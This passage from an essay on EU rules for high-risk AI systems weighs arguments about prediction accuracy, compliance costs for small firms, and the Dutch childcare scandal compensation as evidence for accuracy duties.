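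That argument is much weaker for predictions about people's lives, where complex models have barely beaten simple ones. Lawmakers have less reason to wait for technology to improve these predictions.

The third argument is about cost. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, accuses the EU of "overregulation and excessive demand on high-risk AI systems". Raposo calls the 2026 changes more cosmetic than real, since they mainly gave the EU more time. Xu reports a related concern that heavy obligations hurt small firms most, because they cannot afford the advisers and specialist staff. If compliance costs €300,000 regardless of sales, a company with 1,000 customers can recover that by charging each of them €300, but a newcomer with ten would have to charge each €30,000.

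Supporters of the duties can cite the compensation for the Dutch childcare scandal, which comes to more than €1.2 billion even at the minimum payment for each recognised victim. But accuracy duties would have left the repayment rule in place, so they would have prevented only part of the harm. The EU's main duties for high-risk AI systems do not apply yet, so estimates of their cost and of how many errors they will prevent are still forecasts.
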